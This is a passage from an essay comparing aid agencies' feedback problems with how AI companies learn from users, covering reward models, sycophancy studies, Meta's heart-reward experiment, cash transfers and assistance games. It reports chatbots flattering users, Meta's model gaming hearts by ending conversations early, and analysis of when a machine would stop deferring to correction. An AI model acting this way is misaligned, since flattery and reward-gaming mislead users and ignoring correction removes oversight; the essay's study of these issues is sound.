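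All the agencies did worse in unstable countries than in stable ones, but the gap was much larger for the tightly controlled agencies. The expected rating for the agency with the least freedom was over half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, compared with a difference of about 0.06 points for the agency with the most freedom. Conditions in an unstable country change quickly, and a person working there can respond before head office has approved a new target.

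Honig compared each agency's projects with one another, so the result would not change even if an agency rated all its own projects equally generously. The pattern also held after Honig controlled for whether staff or independent evaluators did the rating. A harder problem is that agencies were not given freedom at random, so the freer ones may also have hired better staff or had better relations with governments. The ratings also measure success by the agencies' standards, which recipients may not share.

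Targets work well for some jobs. *The Power of Letting Go* (Honig, 2019) explains that a count of vaccinated children is close to what a vaccination programme is meant to achieve. Freedom for field staff matters more in work such as improving how a ministry manages transport, where no single number measures success.

Two projects in South Africa show the difference. In the mid-2000s, USAID and Britain's aid ministry, DFID, both tried to help town governments manage money and services. USAID's trainers held sessions on topics chosen in advance and counted who came. The project met its targets, but one person involved said it had only counted "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in the towns for long periods and let them set their own goals. The advisers achieved some lasting changes, and South Africa's national government used the project as a model for its own. This is only one pair of projects,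 and much of the evidence comes from interviews. But South Africa was fairly stable, so it was not an easy test for Honig's theory.

Honig calls what the advisers learned *soft information*, meaning what a skilled person notices but cannot prove to a supervisor. The OpenAI testers who thought the April 2025 update felt slightly off had soft information, but the company trusted its measurements instead. Yet freedom for staff doesn't by itself give recipients power. A field adviser may listen mainly to the mayor, and an AI company's tester may notice an odd tone without knowing how a frightened patient would take it.

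### What USAID's evaluations suggest

USAID recorded its lessons but often failed to use them. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lindsey Moore recalls having to design a regional trade programme quickly after $100 million meant for Pakistan became available. The agency had evaluated many earlier trade projects, but Moore could not find their lessons in time.

Moore's company, DevelopMetrics, later built an AI model to analyse the archive. Experts labelled thousands of passages with the type of project and any lesson. The model used those labels to learn to sort the remaining reports, then grouped the most frequent lessons. One of the top five was that projects lasted when residents shared formal authority over them. In Central America, for example, residents chose the committees that ran solar power and water pumps, set the charges and trained local technicians. Projects that only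 consulted people tended to leave committees that disappeared when the funding ended.

How often a lesson appears in evaluations is weaker evidence than a comparison of projects with and without shared authority, because evaluators read each other's reports and may repeat fashionable advice. USAID was also a client of Moore's company. In the Sierra Leone trial, by contrast, committees survived for years, but chiefs kept most of their influence.

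The archive is better evidence about the agency than about the projects. If evaluators gave the same advice for decades, the agency had plenty of advice. AI can make old reports easier to search, but an official whose promotion depends on spending the budget will still have little reason to read them.

### How users' judgments reach an AI company

An AI company can learn from people while it trains a model, usually by first showing them two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The people who choose may be paid workers or volunteers, and they usually judge an answer within minutes, so tax advice that leads to a fine next year can score well.

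Many researchers blame this method for sycophancy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's well-being, says that assistants learn to endorse doubtful beliefs because people reward affirmation. The evidence is less clear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices, using an AI grader that matched people's labels about 92% of the time. For each, they calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

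| Collection | Who chose | Gap for all claims | Gap when the user's moral or personal claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, people favoured agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right, which is no fault. More worryingly, the last column shows that visitors to a public site often preferred an answer that endorsed a bad moral claim, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred one that did not. The collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the annotators' backgrounds may not explain the whole gap. Training on human choices may not be the only source of flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language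 Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether models are sycophantic before this training begins.

After release, users can send their own judgments by clicking a thumb or a heart. Meta tested training its chatbot directly on such clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict which of the chatbot's messages would get a "Love" reaction, and varied how much this score counted in training. With the heaviest weight, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

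The model had learned to be cheerful and to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations that users wanted to continue. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals because users seldom like being refused.

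Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The other 998,700 or so received none, and nobody can tell from a missing heart whether an answer was useful, useless or harmful. Complaints may be more informative. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer.

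Continued use gives a company data on far more people than clicks do, since every user either comes back or doesn't. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But people also return to a service out of habit or loneliness, not only because it helps them. The struggling Kenyan business owners kept using an adviser that lowered their profits. Usage data also tells a company little about people who never signed up, even though the service can affect them. IDinsight's *Applying AI to improve your program?* warns that farmers who are comfortable with chatbots could take customers from those who are not. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but if it happened, a survey of the chatbot's users could not detect it.

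Paying customers' judgments carry more weight. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, it restored the model within about a day, but only for paying customers. In a clinic or a ministry, the customer is the organisation that signs the contract. Its managers notice if the software is slow, expensive or unpopular with staff, but they may never hear from a patient who went home with the wrong medicine. The organisation stands between the AI company and the recipient, much as a government stands between a donor and a village.

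People can sometimes go to court when none of these routes works for them. In Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged a facial recognition system that police could legally use only to look for listed fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that court-ordered experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and that a court ruled the system unconstitutional. Those people were not users of the system, and most could not have known about the searches. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits that eight American states filed against OpenAI in October 2026. The states' claims are still allegations. Lawsuits can force a company to respond, but they are slow and suited to serious, provable harms, so they will rarely correct small harms spread over millions of people.

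### When asking is worth the cost

Helpers could learn more by asking people what they want, but asking takes time and people's answers may be wrong. Suppose 60% of people want item A and 40% want item B. The right item is worth 10 to a person, the wrong one is worth 2, and asking them subtracts 1 from that value.

| What the helper does | Calculation | Average value per person |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone A | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 | 6.8 |
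| Asks each person, and all answers are right | 10 − 1 | 9.0 |
| Asks each person, and 70% of answers are right | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 | 6.6 |
| Lets a captured committee choose B for everyone | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 | 5.2 |

Asking people what they want is by far the best choice if they answer accurately. It is slightly worse than giving everyone A if answers are 70% accurate, and equally good at 72.5%. Answers can be wrong because people tell the helper what they think it wants to hear, or because they have never tried the item. A committee controlled by powerful residents is worse than not asking at all, because it replaces the majority's choice with the choice of those residents.

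Counting only the replies can also mislead a helper. If everyone who wants A answers and nobody who wants B does, the helper will think the whole village wants A. Everyone then gets A, and the average falls to 6.2 because 60% of people spent time answering without any benefit.

A helper can do better by asking only when it is unsure. Suppose records divide the same people into two equal groups. In the first, 90% want A, so giving everyone A without asking is worth 9.2 per person, more than the 9 from asking. In the second, only 30% want A, so the best guess is B, which is worth 7.6, and asking is better if the answers are accurate. Asking only the second group gives an average of 9.1 per person, which is more than asking everybody gives.

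### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing at the start what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person and the machine are two players who receive the same payoff:

payoff = R(s, h, m; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, h is what the person does, m is what the machine does, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates those probabilities as it observes the person. Both players try to maximize the total expected payoff.

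This differs from training on hearts, where the heart itself is the goal. In an assistance game, a heart would be one piece of evidence about θ, and the machine would gain nothing by collecting hearts from people it had not helped. It would also have a reason to ask a question whenever the answer could change what it should do. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, learned to ask fewer questions.

The same uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same group considered a machine that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person stop it. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, waiting for their decision is worth 6, because they allow the good action and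 stop the bad one. In general, where U is the action's unknown value and E means the average over the possibilities:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Letting a well-informed person decide is always at least as valuable as the best the machine can do alone.

The result is weaker when people make mistakes. If the person in the example decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting. At 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the machine does better by ignoring the person. A machine that underestimates people's judgment would therefore stop deferring to them too soon.

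Certainty causes a similar problem. Once the machine has settled on one description of what a person wants, it treats corrections as uninformative. This is harmless if the description is right, but if the designers left the correct description out of the list of possibilities, the machine could become confident in a wrong one, as Tanzania's planners were confident that farmers would be better off in villages.

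It is also hard to infer what people want from their behaviour. Someone who opens an app at three in the morning may enjoy it, or may wish they could stop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot establish what people want, even with a preference for simple explanations. An AI system also needs an assumption about the mistakes people make, and if that assumption is wrong, it will infer the wrong goal.

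The basic model also includes only one person. A machine that serves a village needs a rule for weighing residents' wants against each other, and its designers have to choose that rule because it can't be derived mathematically. Even with one person, the calculations quickly become enormous. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) made progress on this with an assistant for the building game Minecraft that handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and reduced the number of actions people needed to build houses. But a player can see at once that a wall is in the wrong place, while people can rarely spot bad medical or financial advice so quickly.

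### Cash as a way to let recipients choose

An aid agency can avoid guessing what people want by giving them money. In the example with items A and B, people who got cash could each buy the right item if a local shop sold both at a fair price. The agency would also learn from what they bought.

In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied how cash affects a whole local economy. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. A lottery decided which of 653 villages received the money, and some areas got more than others. At its peak, the programme injected cash equal to more than 15% of the local economy's annual output.

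Recipients spent more and owned more. Their neighbours who received nothing also spent more, because much of the money went to local businesses, which then paid local people. The researchers estimate that each dollar given increased local economic activity by about $2.50, although the margin of error is wide. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, probably because local shops and mills had spare capacity and could serve more customers. The Mexican experiment found no detectable effect of cash on prices, but prices might react differently in an isolated place after a failed harvest.

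A fair test of any other programme is whether it does more good than giving recipients the same amount of money. McIntosh and Zeitlin's *Cash versus Kind* reports such a test in Rwanda of Gikuriro, a USAID-funded programme that combined nutrition and hygiene lessons with savings groups and other help. In a trial across 248 villages, some villages got Gikuriro, while households in others got cash that cost about as much, a little over $100 per household. After about a year, neither had improved children's growth, diets or anaemia. Gikuriro increased savings more, while cash reduced debt more and also led families to buy productive assets. A much larger cash payment, of more than $500, did improve children's diets and growth.

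The trial therefore shows that many families, given the choice, put paying off debt ahead of the programme's goals, not that cash was better at feeding children. USAID could have learned this from a survey, but people who are asked about nutrition may say they care about it.

Cash only helps people get things that are for sale and that they know to buy. In the 1980s a Bangladeshi family with money could have bought another tubewell but would not have known to buy an arsenic test. Families also tend to buy too little of things that protect their neighbours, such as deworming pills. The closest AI equivalent to cash would be a budget that a clinic could spend on any company's model, or on another nurse. Free credits for a single company's model are more like a box of food, because the clinic can't spend them on anything else.

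### How far AI differs from aid

A person using an AI assistant can reject an answer or ask a second question, as well as switch to a rival. The assistant can also give each person a different answer at almost no extra cost, whereas an agency that drills one well for a village must choose a single site for everyone. If asking reduces the benefit by 0.1 instead of 1 in the example above, the net benefit is 9.9 with accurate answers and 7.5 if only 70% are right, both better than giving everyone A. These are strong reasons to expect AI companies to correct mistakes that aid agencies have repeated for decades, and OpenAI's five-day reversal of the flattering update supports that expectation.

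But leaving is useful only to people who can tell that the help is bad. Anyone can see when a soap doesn't clean, but a patient may be unable to tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one, and will probably judge the answer by how clear and kind it sounds. The Turkish students who used an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but lost that advantage on the exam. This is also a problem for Easterly's argument, because customers reward what satisfies them, which may not be what benefits them.

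An assistant needs to know about people to tailor its help to them, but that knowledge can also make it more likely to tell them what they already believe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question made the models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they should not have.

Many people cannot switch chatbots because an organisation chose theirs, sometimes in place of a human adviser. IDinsight points out that a farmer may follow advice partly to avoid disappointing an adviser they know, and the adviser may feel responsible for the harvest. If a chatbot replaces the adviser, the farmer can still ignore the advice but has nobody to hold responsible for it.

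How closely AI resembles aid therefore depends on who chose the system and whether people can judge its results. The resemblance is weakest for an adult who uses several chatbots to write letters and can see which letter is best. It is much stronger for a patient at one of Penda's clinics, who can refuse a treatment but may not know that software suggested it. It is strongest for families scored by the South American child-risk model, because nobody asks for their feedback.
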